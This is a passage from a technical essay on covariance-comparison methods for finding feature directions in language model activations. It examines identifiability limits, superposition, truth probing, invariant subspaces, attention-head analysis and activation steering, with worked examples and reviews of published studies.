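Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near ties have almost the same effect. If the true ratios were 4 and 3.9, then with 1,000 independent samples in each set the typical error in either ratio would be about 0.25, so the eigenvectors could mix the two features in almost any proportion. Near ties are also easy to produce by accident. For example, a foreground with more French will probably raise the variance of features for French grammar, French place names and accented letters, all by similar factors.

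Correlation between features causes a different error. The "cat−car" example in the previous section showed that a change in correlation alone can produce a large ratio, but correlation also distorts the result when a feature's variance really does change. In the earlier example, only the variance of "French" rises to 4. If "French" and "formal" are also uncorrelated in the background but have a correlation of 0.5 in the foreground, perhaps because the French texts include many contracts, the top eigenvector has a ratio of 4.3 and its pattern lies at 13° instead of 0°. The other eigenvector has a pattern at 77° and a ratio of 0.70, so some feature appears to have become less variable, although none has.

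Having the same correlation in both sets doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.5 in each, the top pattern is still 8° off. The derivation holds only if the features are uncorrelated in both sets, and features in natural text seldom are.

The derivation also assumes that each feature has the same direction in both conditions. In *Analysis of Broadband GEVD-Based Blind Source Separation*, Redif, Pestana and Proudler express this as the sources' statistics changing while the mixing matrix stays the same. A stationary microphone in a quiet room nearly satisfies this assumption, but a language model may not, because it can represent a concept differently in different contexts. For example, under the role-binding scheme proposed by Zhang and McCoy, "chef" would have different vectors as a subject and as an object.

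A small shift in one feature can produce a spurious direction. Suppose two perpendicular features, at 0° and 90°, each have variance 1 in both sets, but the one at 0° moves to 10° in the foreground. Neither feature has become more variable, yet the top eigenvector has a variance ratio of 1.17 and lies at 50°, halfway between the two features' foreground directions.

### More features than dimensions

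Superposition is the most serious obstacle, because it rules out a square *A*. A covariance matrix in *d* dimensions is symmetric, so it contains *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate numbers, and two of them contain *d*(*d* + 1). Each feature has *d* + 1 unknowns. Its direction takes *d* − 1 numbers once its length is fixed, and its two variances take one each. With *m* features, the unknowns can be recovered in general only if

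*m*(*d* + 1) ≤ *d*(*d* + 1),

which means *m* ≤ *d*. For activations with 4,096 entries, the two matrices hold about 16.8 million numbers. A dictionary of 40,960 features would have ten times as many unknowns. Independent sources of noise count as well, since each one acts as another column of *A*.

When *m* = *d*, there are exactly as many numbers as unknowns, so any two covariance matrices fit the favourable case perfectly, provided the background one is invertible. Some set of *d* directions always has uncorrelated readings in both conditions, even if the model that produced the activations has a hundred times as many features. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the assumptions hold. Relatedly, Parra and Sajda warn that a method with no data to spare is not robust to estimation errors.

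The problem appears even in two dimensions. With "French" still at 0° and "formal" at 60°, we add a third feature, "legal", at 120°. All three have variance 1 in the background. In the foreground, "French" and "formal" rise to 4 while "legal" stays at 1. Because the three directions are evenly spaced, the background variance is 1.5 in every direction, so the eigenvectors of the ratio are the principal components of the foreground.

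The top eigenvector lies at 30°, midway between "French" and "formal", with a ratio of 4. It is perpendicular to "legal", so a reading along it picks up only the other two features, equally. The other eigenvector lies at 120°, along "legal". Its ratio is 2, although the variance of "legal" hasn't changed, because a reading along 120° also picks up "French" and "formal" at half strength. Multiplying by Σ_B doesn't change these directions, because here it stretches all directions equally.

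A researcher looking at these results would probably conclude that the model has a feature at 30° whose variance quadrupled and one at 120° whose variance doubled. That would be a reasonable reading, because such a model would produce exactly the same covariances:

| Dictionary | Directions | Background variances | Foreground variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features | 0°, 60°, 120° | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |
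| Two features | 30°, 120° | 1.5, 1.5 | 6, 3 |

No method that uses only these two covariance matrices can tell the dictionaries apart, however much text the researcher collects. Methods that rely on sparsity or other departures from a normal distribution use information that the matrices don't contain.

### When only one feature changes

The counting argument applies to recovering every feature. A researcher who wants only one can sometimes have it, even under heavy superposition. Suppose that exactly one feature changes its variance, from *b* to *f*, and that its covariances with all the other features stay the same. Everything else then cancels in the subtraction:

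Σ_F − Σ_B = (*f* − *b*)*aa*ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, which is the feature's direction. This holds even if the other features outnumber the dimensions, the other features are correlated with one another, and there is noise, as long as all of this is the same in both conditions.

In the plane with three features, suppose that only "French" rises to 4. The difference of the covariances then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lies at 0°. Taking this difference is contrastive PCA with α = 1, which is the right choice when the covariances are exact. It did badly in the previous section, when sampling error in a high-variance direction swamped a real change.

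The ratio method finds the same direction after the correction. Substituting the rank-one difference into Σ_F*w* = λΣ_B*w* gives (λ − 1)Σ_B*w* = (*f* − *b*)(*a*ᵀ*w*)*a*, so for any λ other than 1, the pattern Σ_B*w* is a multiple of *a*. But the ratio for "French" in the plane is too low, 3 instead of 4, because any direction in the plane that picks up "French" also picks up at least one of the other two.

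If several features change and they are uncorrelated, then by the same algebra every pattern with λ ≠ 1 lies in the space spanned by the changed features. When two or three features change in a space of 4,096 dimensions, this narrows the search to two or three dimensions, even if the individual patterns are mixtures.

A mixture can also produce a rank-one difference, so rank one doesn't prove that a single feature has changed. Suppose the foreground adds a batch of French contracts that push "French" and "formal" up and down together by the same amount. The difference is then a multiple of (*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*a*₁ + *a*₂)ᵀ, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two features' directions. It has rank one, and its eigenvector lies at 30°, along the mixture *a*₁ + *a*₂. The rank is the number of independent ways in which the activations have become more or less variable, and one such way can involve many features.

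How much the exception helps therefore depends on the choice of text. A researcher can try to build two sets of text that differ only in how much one property varies. But changing one property of the text may alter many features inside the model, and the researcher can't tell from the covariances alone whether it has.

### More than two conditions

Adding conditions helps with some of these problems. Two features with the same ratio in one comparison may have different ratios in another, so the second comparison can separate them. Two covariance matrices always have a set of directions that are uncorrelated in both, but three usually don't, so extra conditions can also show that the assumptions are wrong.

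In the plane with three features, the eigenvectors at 30° and 120° gave uncorrelated readings in both the background and the foreground. But in a third set of text, where only "formal" has variance 4 and the other features have variance 1, the two readings have a correlation of 0.45. A dictionary of two independently varying features at 30° and 120° could not produce this correlation, so the two-feature description must be wrong.

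It is easier to show that two features are too few than to find all three. *Weight adjusted tensor method for blind separation of underdetermined mixtures* (Tichavský and Koldovský, 2011) extends the count to any number of conditions. In *d* dimensions, *M* covariances contain *Md*(*d* + 1)/2 numbers, and *m* features have *m*(*d* + *M* − 1) unknowns. With two dimensions and three features, this gives 3*M* numbers for 3*M* + 3 unknowns, so adding conditions never provides enough numbers to determine the features. In three dimensions, four features can be separated if there are at least four conditions. The number of separable features can grow with the square of the dimension, but the theorem that shows this requires at least as many conditions as features.

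An older guarantee, due to Kruskal, needs somewhat fewer conditions. If the directions and the variances have no special alignments, it guarantees recovery when *m* ≤ *d* + *M*/2 − 1, up to a ceiling of 2*d* − 2 features. With two conditions this gives the familiar *m* ≤ *d*, and every two conditions after that allow one more feature. Recovering 8,000 features in 4,096 dimensions with this guarantee would take 7,810 different sets of text, each with its own pattern of variances. The count of numbers and unknowns would permit as few as four. The true requirement lies somewhere between four sets, which are necessary, and 7,810, which are sufficient, and the features would still have to be uncorrelated within every set.

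Even a complete dictionary would not give a perfect reading of each feature. Tichavský and Koldovský show that when there are more sources than channels, the best filter for a source in a given condition is the inverse of that condition's covariance times the source's pattern. The filter changes from one condition to the next, and some interference remains however long the recording is. When they separated 16 voices from 9 mixtures, the results were intelligible, but each voice had only one to about three times the power of the remaining interference. So in a language model with superposition, a feature can have a definite pattern even though no single filter reads it cleanly.

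### Are concepts orthogonal after whitening?

Other work argues that a model's concepts are orthogonal if we measure angles after whitening. If so, filters and patterns would coincide in the whitened space, and orthogonality might help distinguish features from mixtures.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that training does not determine the angles between directions. If we multiply every row of the unembedding matrix by an invertible matrix *T* and every final activation by *T*^(−T), the angles change, but the inner products between rows and activations, which are the next-token scores, stay the same, and so do the model's outputs. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) demonstrates the same thing on image classifiers. The more unevenly the experiment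 stretched the representations, the more the cosine similarities and nearest neighbours changed, while the network still computed the same function.

The ratio method is unaffected by this freedom. When *T* multiplies all the activations, each eigenvector is multiplied by *T*^(−T), and its ratio and its reading on every token stay the same. Principal components do not have this property. But any claim that two features are orthogonal, or that a direction is close to a known feature, requires a choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

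Park and colleagues choose the inner product based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English–French and male–female are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes every such pair orthogonal. To find one, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. They sample from the vocabulary because separable concepts may well be correlated in running text. Under this assumption and some conditions on the number of concepts, a causal inner product has to satisfy an equation involving the covariance of the unembedding rows. The equation leaves *d* numbers free. They say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use the simplest choice, which amounts to whitening by that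 covariance.

They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". After whitening, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions made some sense, since the ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the four language pairs. To steer the model, they multiplied a concept's direction in the vocabulary by the inverse covariance and added the result to the final activation. For the prompt "Long live the", a strong enough push towards "female" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

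*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, the follow-up by Park and colleagues, extends the approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The concepts come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The paper predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and reports that the measured vectors fit this prediction.

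In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. They ran the published code on five nonsense categories, each of on the order of a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same orthogonality. Joy and sadness also came out orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The pattern appeared even when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

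If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted relations would hold for any categories, even arbitrary ones. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the relations hold only approximately. But random vectors are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, with a typical cosine of about 1/√*n* in *n* dimensions, or 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model. Golechha and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality is meaningful only if the vectors are clearly closer to orthogonal than this baseline.

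Their objection to the orthogonality evidence is convincing, and it also weakens the steering evidence. At the final layer, pushing along one concept's direction changes the score for another concept by exactly the inner product of the two directions under whitening. If nearly all directions are nearly orthogonal under whitening, then nearly all of them can be steered without disturbing the others, including directions for invented concepts. Two of Park and colleagues' findings survive the objection. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The verb concepts also overlap with one another, as do the languages, and the baseline does not predict these departures from orthogonality. Both findings depend on choosing the concepts in advance, and both concern the model's output layer, since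 the study did not look at intermediate activations.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on the causal inner product. But orthogonality is even less informative for covariance-ratio eigenvectors than it was for the WordNet concepts. After whitening by Σ_B, the eigenvectors come from a symmetric matrix, so the calculation can always return them as perpendicular directions, even when one is a mixture, like the one at 30°, and the other is a feature, like the "legal" feature at 120°.

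## What have covariance comparisons found in language models?

The mixtures in the previous section came from invented examples, where we knew the true feature directions. Nobody knows them for a trained language model, so researchers who compare covariances in these models rely on indirect tests, such as whether readings along a direction predict a label, or whether changing the activation along it changes the output. Many mixtures of features would also pass these tests. It also matters whether a test concerns a single eigenvector or only the space that several eigenvectors span.

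### Finding truth without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (Burns and colleagues, 2023) looks for a truth direction without using truth labels. It uses pairs of inputs that make opposite claims, such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No", so one member of each pair must be true and the other false. It trains a probe that turns an activation *x* into a probability σ(θᵀ*x*), where θ is the probe's direction and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training minimises a consistency loss, which is high when the probabilities for a pair don't add up to one, and a confidence loss, which is high when both are close to 0.5. The confidence loss is needed because a probe that gave 0.5 for every input would be perfectly consistent.

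Any yes-or-no property that flips within every pair satisfies both losses as well as truth does. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the method can find features other than truth and showed this happening in experiments.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what the confidence and consistency losses each contribute. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using nine datasets and 30 random starting points for each. On the five datasets where the method worked well, its average accuracy was between 87% and 100%. Without the confidence loss, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. It stayed below 75% even when they ruled out the all-0.5 answer by other means, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that answer. Without the consistency loss, accuracy stayed above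 80%.

Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction θ in which the activations hardly vary, because every reading is close to zero, and so is the sum of any two. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions by favouring high variance. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with the confidence loss alone, the probes had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first principal component. Favouring high variance is a crude remedy, since truth may not have high variance. The method needs a direction along which the sum of the two readings varies little *compared with* the readings themselves.

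That is a comparison of variances, and an eigenproblem can solve it directly, without a random starting point. Let *X*₊ and *X*₋ hold the centred activations for the two halves of the pairs, with one row per pair, and let *X* hold all the rows together. The sum *C* = *X*₊ + *X*₋ keeps what the members of a pair share, and the difference *D* = *X*₋ − *X*₊ keeps what distinguishes them. Schouten and Bloem tried both ways of comparing their variances with the overall variance. One takes eigenvectors of *D*ᵀ*D* − *X*ᵀ*X*, a difference of covariances as in contrastive PCA. The other, the ratio method, solves *D*ᵀ*Dw* = λ*X*ᵀ*Xw*.

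The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly on five of the datasets. The third column gives results for a simpler method, also from Burns and colleagues, that takes the top principal component of the pair differences without comparing it with anything.

| Dataset and token | Contrast-Consistent Search, worst to best run | Top principal component of *D* | Difference form | Ratio form |
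|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92–92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), answer | 49–90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?), answer | 51–68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

The cities row is the study's best evidence for comparing variances. The top principal component of the pair differences classified truth at 51%, which is chance, but the second reached 97%. So the pair differences contained a truth direction, but another direction varied more. Comparing their variance with the overall variance put the truth direction first, without any labels. The same thing happened with the Amazon reviews, where the second component reached 92%, and with the comparisons, where the fourth reached 94%.

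High accuracy still shows only that the readings separate the two classes. A direction that captured both truth and some weaker property could also score 99%.

### One vector for reading and writing

Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find two vectors, a filter that reads truth from an activation and a pattern along which the activation must move to turn a true statement into a false one. Each vector seems recoverable from one half of the data. The sum *C* should have no variance along the filter, because the readings of a pair cancel. The difference *D* should vary only along the pattern, because only truth changes within a pair.

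Expanding the products shows why this doesn't work. Write *M* for the cross-terms *X*₊ᵀ*X*₋ + *X*₋ᵀ*X*₊. Then

*C*ᵀ*C* = *X*ᵀ*X* + *M* and *D*ᵀ*D* = *X*ᵀ*X* − *M*.

Subtracting *X*ᵀ*X* leaves *M* in one case and −*M* in the other. These matrices have the same eigenvectors in the opposite order, so the direction along which the sum varies least is also the one along which the difference varies most. Dividing by the overall variance has the same result, because the two ratios along any direction add up to 2. Both forms therefore return one vector instead of two, and Schouten and Bloem conclude that they force the reading and writing directions to be equal.

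A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the model writes truth at 0° and a property that both members of a pair share, such as the topic, at 60°, each with variance 1. The right direction for reading truth is −30°, perpendicular to the topic, and the right direction for writing it is 0°. The difference form returns −15°, which is halfway between them and correct for neither purpose. The ratio form returns −30°, the correct reading direction, and multiplying it by *X*ᵀ*X*, the correction from the previous section, turns it to exactly 0°. The ratio form therefore loses less than Schouten and Bloem suggest, as long as nobody uses the raw eigenvector for steering.

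In this example, the top principal component of *D* would also lie at 0°, since only truth changes within a pair. On the real cities data, that component was useless at the full stop, evidently because the members of a pair differed in more than truth.

### When truth is not the leading direction

In COPA, a second property flips within each pair. Each item describes an event, such as a host serving dinner to his guests, and offers two possible causes or effects. Each pair is the same prompt with "1" or "2" at the end. Contrast-Consistent Search averaged 59% accuracy on these pairs, but its best run reached 68%, which suggests that the model represents the answer somewhere.

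Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme readings along the top eigenvector of the difference form. The high readings came from unpleasant options, such as the guests going hungry, and the low readings from pleasant ones, such as the guests being gracious. The two options in a COPA item often differ in sentiment as well as in plausibility, and the difference in sentiment was stronger. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

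The sentiment interpretation is plausible, but it is based on extreme examples, and a direction that mixed sentiment with something else could produce the same list. The 70% is modest evidence for the second eigenvector, because a researcher needs labels to find out that it is the useful one, and the second principal component of the plain pair differences did about as well, at 71%.

Schouten and Bloem suggest using the eigenvalues to check whether the pairs isolate one feature. If they do, the first eigenvalue should be well above the others, as it was for the Amazon reviews. The spectrum was flatter for COPA and flatter still for SNLI, and Contrast-Consistent Search also gave unstable results on both datasets. A flat spectrum is good evidence that several properties flip within the pairs, but a single large eigenvalue is weaker evidence that only one does, because two properties that always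 flip together also produce just one large eigenvalue.

The cities data shows how to separate such properties. Schouten and Bloem wrote each statement in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for directions along which the versions differed. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements naming the right country from those naming the wrong one, regardless of any "not". The third separated negated statements from plain ones. The right-country direction corresponds to the "close association" that worried Marks and Tegmark. Only the negated versions make it possible to separate this association from truth.

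This is a test of single eigenvectors, and a mixture of truth and negation would have failed it, because the plotted readings would not have separated so cleanly. Schouten and Bloem report that three orthogonal directions together encode truth and polarity, but the number three and the orthogonality come from the design and the method. The averages of four versions can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen orthogonal. The finding about the model is that the eigenvectors lined up with properties that have names.

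### Meaning-changing edits against paraphrases

Another way to choose the two sets is to edit the same sentence, either keeping its meaning or changing it. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups, each with an anchor sentence, 20 paraphrases of it and 20 sentences with a changed meaning. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and the changed sentences range from a question about France's currency to one about the longest river in South America. In each group, they used ten sentences of each kind to find the directions and the other ten to test them. They studied nine open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

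For each edited sentence, Dasgupta and colleagues took the activation at the final token and subtracted the anchor's. The differences for the meaning changes form the foreground matrix, and those for the paraphrases form the background matrix, with a small ε added as regularisation. They solved the ratio problem and kept the leading eigenvectors, usually 32. Activations change a lot along high-ratio directions when the meaning changes, and little when only the wording does. Dasgupta and colleagues call the span of these eigenvectors the invariant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it the nuisance subspace.

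Covariance-ratio eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular, so Dasgupta and colleagues replaced them with perpendicular vectors that span the same space. Each new vector after the first combines several eigenvectors. Most of their tests therefore concern the 32-dimensional space as a whole and would give the same result for any set of vectors that spanned it.

One of these tests takes the average activations of two different groups and computes the vector from one to the other. The nuisance energy is the share of this vector's squared length that falls outside the invariant subspace. If the subspace captures meaning, the share should be small. These are the values for LLaMA:

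| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.7320 | 0.5584 | 0.8851 | 0.9572 | 0.9689 |
| Contrastive PCA | 0.0323 | 0.0676 | 0.0691 | 0.0590 | 0.0152 |
| Ratio method | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0085 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

The very large gap between the ratio method and PCA is less impressive because the score is close to what the ratio method optimises. The method selects directions along which sentences with different meanings lie far apart, and the score measures how much of the distance between such sentences lies along those directions. Contrastive PCA, which also uses information about which edits change the meaning, closes most of the gap. PCA's scores also vary considerably with the set-up. For one representative pair of groups, Dasgupta and colleagues report 0.52 at layer 8 and 0.59 at layer 12. On a separate set of ambiguous sentences,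 PCA averaged 0.117 across models at layer 3, and the ratio method averaged 0.023.

Each group's subspace also comes from only ten paraphrases and ten meaning changes, so more than 4,000 of the roughly 4,096 dimensions have no measured background variance. A large ratio may therefore be the small-sample artefact described earlier.

Ten meaning changes also produce a foreground matrix of rank ten at most, so at most ten of the 32 directions can have a ratio above zero. By the algebra of the ratio problem, those ten lie in the space spanned by the group's differences from the anchor. PCA on the same 21 sentences, with 32 directions allowed, would cover that entire space, so it should leave no more of a vector outside than those ten directions do. The published scores of 0.97 and 0.005 are hard to reconcile with this, unless they come from matrices pooled over many groups.

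Dasgupta and colleagues also intervened on the models. They replaced one component of the anchor's activation with the same component from another sentence, the donor, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Component replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a changed meaning, same group | Donor from another group |
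|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.986 |
| Nuisance | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.072–0.079 |

In the other eight models too, replacing the invariant component with a paraphrase's hardly changed the output, while replacing it with an unrelated sentence's changed it a great deal. This is better evidence than the nuisance energy because it involves the model's output. But the swaps differ in size, so the table partly measures how far each one moved the activation. The method picked directions along which paraphrases barely differ from the anchor, so swapping in a paraphrase's invariant component barely moves the activation. The low nuisance energy implies that unrelated sentences differ from the anchor almost entirely within the invariant subspace, so swapping in their component outside it also moves the activation very little.

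In the nuisance row, paraphrases disturbed the output more than unrelated sentences did, which would be strange if the nuisance component contained only information about wording. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that it probably mixes surface form with leftover meaning.

In one experiment, swapping along the top eigenvector alone changed the output about as much as swapping all 32 dimensions. That direction seems to matter for the output, but this doesn't show that it is a single feature. Replacing a question about French with one about a river changes the topic, the place, the kind of answer and much else. A direction that blended all of these would also vary strongly under the edits, vary little under paraphrasing and change the output when swapped.

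### What attention heads match on

The clearest test with a known answer comes from a study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The inner product of one token's query with another's key is a score that determines how much the first token attends to the second. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of the two tokens produce a high score.

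They compare two averages of the matrix *qk*ᵀ, where *q* is a query and *k* is a key. One average covers pairs that match in some property, and the other covers pairs that don't:

Δ*C* = E[*qk*ᵀ | match] − E[*qk*ᵀ | mismatch].

Δ*C* is a difference rather than a ratio, and it relates two kinds of vector, queries and keys, instead of describing the spread of one. Because it isn't symmetric, Lee and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which returns pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. They use "covariance" loosely, since they don't subtract the means.

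To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task. Each of 16 items has a label and two hidden codes, which are lists of random signs (+1 or −1) of length *r*₁ and *r*₂. A selector contains one item's codes but not its label, and the head has to find that item and report its label. For each query, they took one key with a matching first code and one with a different first code, keeping the second code the same in both. The second code's contribution then cancels in the subtraction, so Δ*C* should have rank *r*₁.

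The method recovered the right ranks as long as the two codes together were shorter than the number of dimensions in the head (8 or 16). When they were longer, the head stored them in superposition, and the method failed. The cancellation in the formula still holds in that case, but the directions of two codes of length 6 must overlap in 8 dimensions, so an 8 × 8 matrix can't show them separately.

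Where there was room, Lee and colleagues swapped two keys' coordinates within the recovered subspaces for both codes, and all of the head's attention moved from the correct item to the other one. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. So the method had found the right subspaces, and the random control makes this evidence stronger than a swap alone would be.

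Within each space, though, the method does not determine the directions. The signs in a code are independent and have equal variance, so each contributes equally to Δ*C*, and rotating the code would leave the signs' statistics in the formula unchanged. This tie, described in the previous section, matters because the trained heads treated the signs separately. When Lee and colleagues examined the weights, they found that each sign in the query interacted mainly with the same sign in the key. The model used single signs as its units, while the method returned whole codes. Lee and colleagues note that the method depends on a human definition of the feature, which may not match the model's own unit.

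Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some attention heads in these models act as filters. Given a list of items and a request for the fruits, for example, they attend to the fruits. Lee and colleagues took 2,000 such prompts and compared tokens in the requested category with tokens outside it. In the Llama model, Δ*C* had rank one for each of five categories. Swapping keys' coordinates within the space spanned by all five directions shifted attention from one category to another, such as from fruits to animals, much more than swapping them within a random five-dimensional space did. Some of the attention didn't shift, so the heads must use other properties too.

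The rank of one is less informative than it sounds. Without centring, the average of *qk*ᵀ is the average query times the average key, plus the covariance between them. The average query over the prompts that ask for fruit is the same whichever tokens we compare. If the rest of the query's variation is unrelated to the individual keys, the covariance terms are zero, and Δ*C* is the average query times the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of the other items. It then has rank one because it is a product of two vectors. The key direction is an ordinary difference of means in this case, and it would also reflect anything else that fruit words have in common.

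A second experiment looked at how a model answers questions such as which box the jam is in, after reading a list of nine objects and their boxes. Earlier research had found that models use both the object's position in the list, so the third object goes with the third box, and the object's identity. Lee and colleagues built a contrast for each mechanism. The position subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity subspace usually had rank 9 or 10. Exchanging coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention to a different box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The position subspace also worked for objects that hadn't appeared in the data used to find it.

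Since the attention score is linear in the query, they could also divide it into a part from position, a part from identity and a remainder. But where the position and identity subspaces overlap, this method assigns the overlap to whichever one they remove first. They remove position first because its subspace has the lower rank. That is a reasonable convention, but it isn't evidence that the overlap concerns position.

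### Filtering a difference of means

Contrastive Covariance Steering uses covariances to correct a steering direction computed from means. To make a model write about a concept, we can steer along the average activation of texts about it minus an overall average. If those texts are also mostly about cooking, steering along this direction will add cooking too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove such unwanted content without knowing what it is.

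They collect activations for many concepts and take the mean of all the class averages as a common centre. For each class, they compute the scatter *S*, the average outer product of its activations measured from that centre. For a target concept, they then find the leading eigenvectors of

*S*_target − *r* × (average *S* of the other classes),

where *r* is a weight chosen by the researcher. This is contrastive PCA with *r* in the role of α, except that each scatter also contains the displacement of the class average from the centre. A class can therefore contribute to a direction by varying along it or by sitting far out along it. The last step projects the target's displacement onto the space that the eigenvectors span, often with 32 dimensions, and steers with the result. No single eigenvector is ever tested or used on its own.

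Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built a skewed dataset with about 90% of the examples from one topic. In the skewed data, the displacement's cosine with the planted topic's direction was 0.849 before filtering and 0.071 after.

Filtering also improved steering. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The skew cut the unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306. An oracle baseline, which subtracted the topic's known direction from the vector, scored 0.583. The filtered vector scored 0.543 without topic labels, closing about 86% of the gap between the skewed unfiltered vector and the oracle.

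This test is unusually informative because the researchers knew one component of the mixture in advance and could measure its removal. The filter can remove a topic direction only if the other classes vary along it and *r* is large enough. For example, suppose a topic makes up 90% of the target's texts and 20% of the others', and that its strength is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. If the common centre stays near 0.2, the scatter along the topic direction is 0.58 for the target and 0.16 for a typical other class. With *r* = 1, the filter would treat the topic direction as specific to the target and keep it. It would remove the direction only if *r* exceeded about 3.6. Xenos and colleagues tuned *r* separately for each concept. On AxBench, with 32 dimensions, tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.61 at *r* = 1 to 0.75.

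In ordinary use, the method beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks and all three models. The scores for Gemma-2-9B are typical:

| Method | Truthful and informative answers | AxBench (0–2) | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
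| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on AxBench for all three models. Language models assigned the scores, but 23 human raters who read 296 of the AxBench responses ranked the five methods they saw in the same order.

A good steering score doesn't show which part of a method deserves the credit. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, investigated this for a related technique. A conceptor is a soft filter fitted to a single covariance matrix, so it involves no comparison of two conditions. For a target trait such as sycophancy, it retains the directions in which activations vary when the model displays the trait, and its complement *I* − *C* shrinks them. The full intervention replaces an activation *h* with

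*m* + β(*I* − *C*)(*h* − *m*),

where *m* is the average activation for the trait and β is a gain. This looks like a way of suppressing the trait's characteristic directions. But a direction with variance λ ends up multiplied by β/(1 + α²λ), where α is a setting of the filter. With the values that Razdan and Balamurugan took over from earlier work, β = 2 and α = 0.05, only a direction with a variance above 400 would shrink. The largest variance across three models and seven traits was about 82. The "suppressing" map therefore stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

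Their control sets *C* to zero but keeps everything else, including the centre *m* and the gain. This leaves a push away from the trait's average activation that doesn't use covariance. They compared 480 pairs of responses, with and without the matrix, across three models and four traits. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average differences in how strongly the text expressed the trait lay between −4.75 and 5.25, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. The matrix changed the wording of 285 of the 480 responses, but it didn't consistently strengthen or weaken the trait.

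Some of those intervals are too wide to rule out a real effect, and Razdan and Balamurugan generated responses for this comparison at only one setting. At larger values of α, the matrix moves the activations much more and might matter. But if they had compared only with the unmodified model, they would have attributed any effect of the average to the covariance matrix.

Contrastive Covariance Steering does better under a similar control. Xenos and colleagues steered with the same displacement with and without the projection, and the projection raised the AxBench score by 0.17 to 0.19 in all three models. For a plain difference of means, the gain was 0.28 to 0.36. So the covariances contribute something there. However, the filter can remove a confound only if it also appears in the other classes. If every text about the target concept were also written as a list, and no other class used lists,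 only the target class would have scatter along the "list" direction. The filter would keep that direction, and the steering vector would still mix the concept with the format.

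## Does training a probe find the feature direction?

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can label each text for it and train a probe to predict the labels. The resulting direction at least relates to a concept chosen in advance. But one of the oldest ways to train a linear probe also compares two covariances, and it has the same problems as the ratio method.

### A classifier from a covariance ratio

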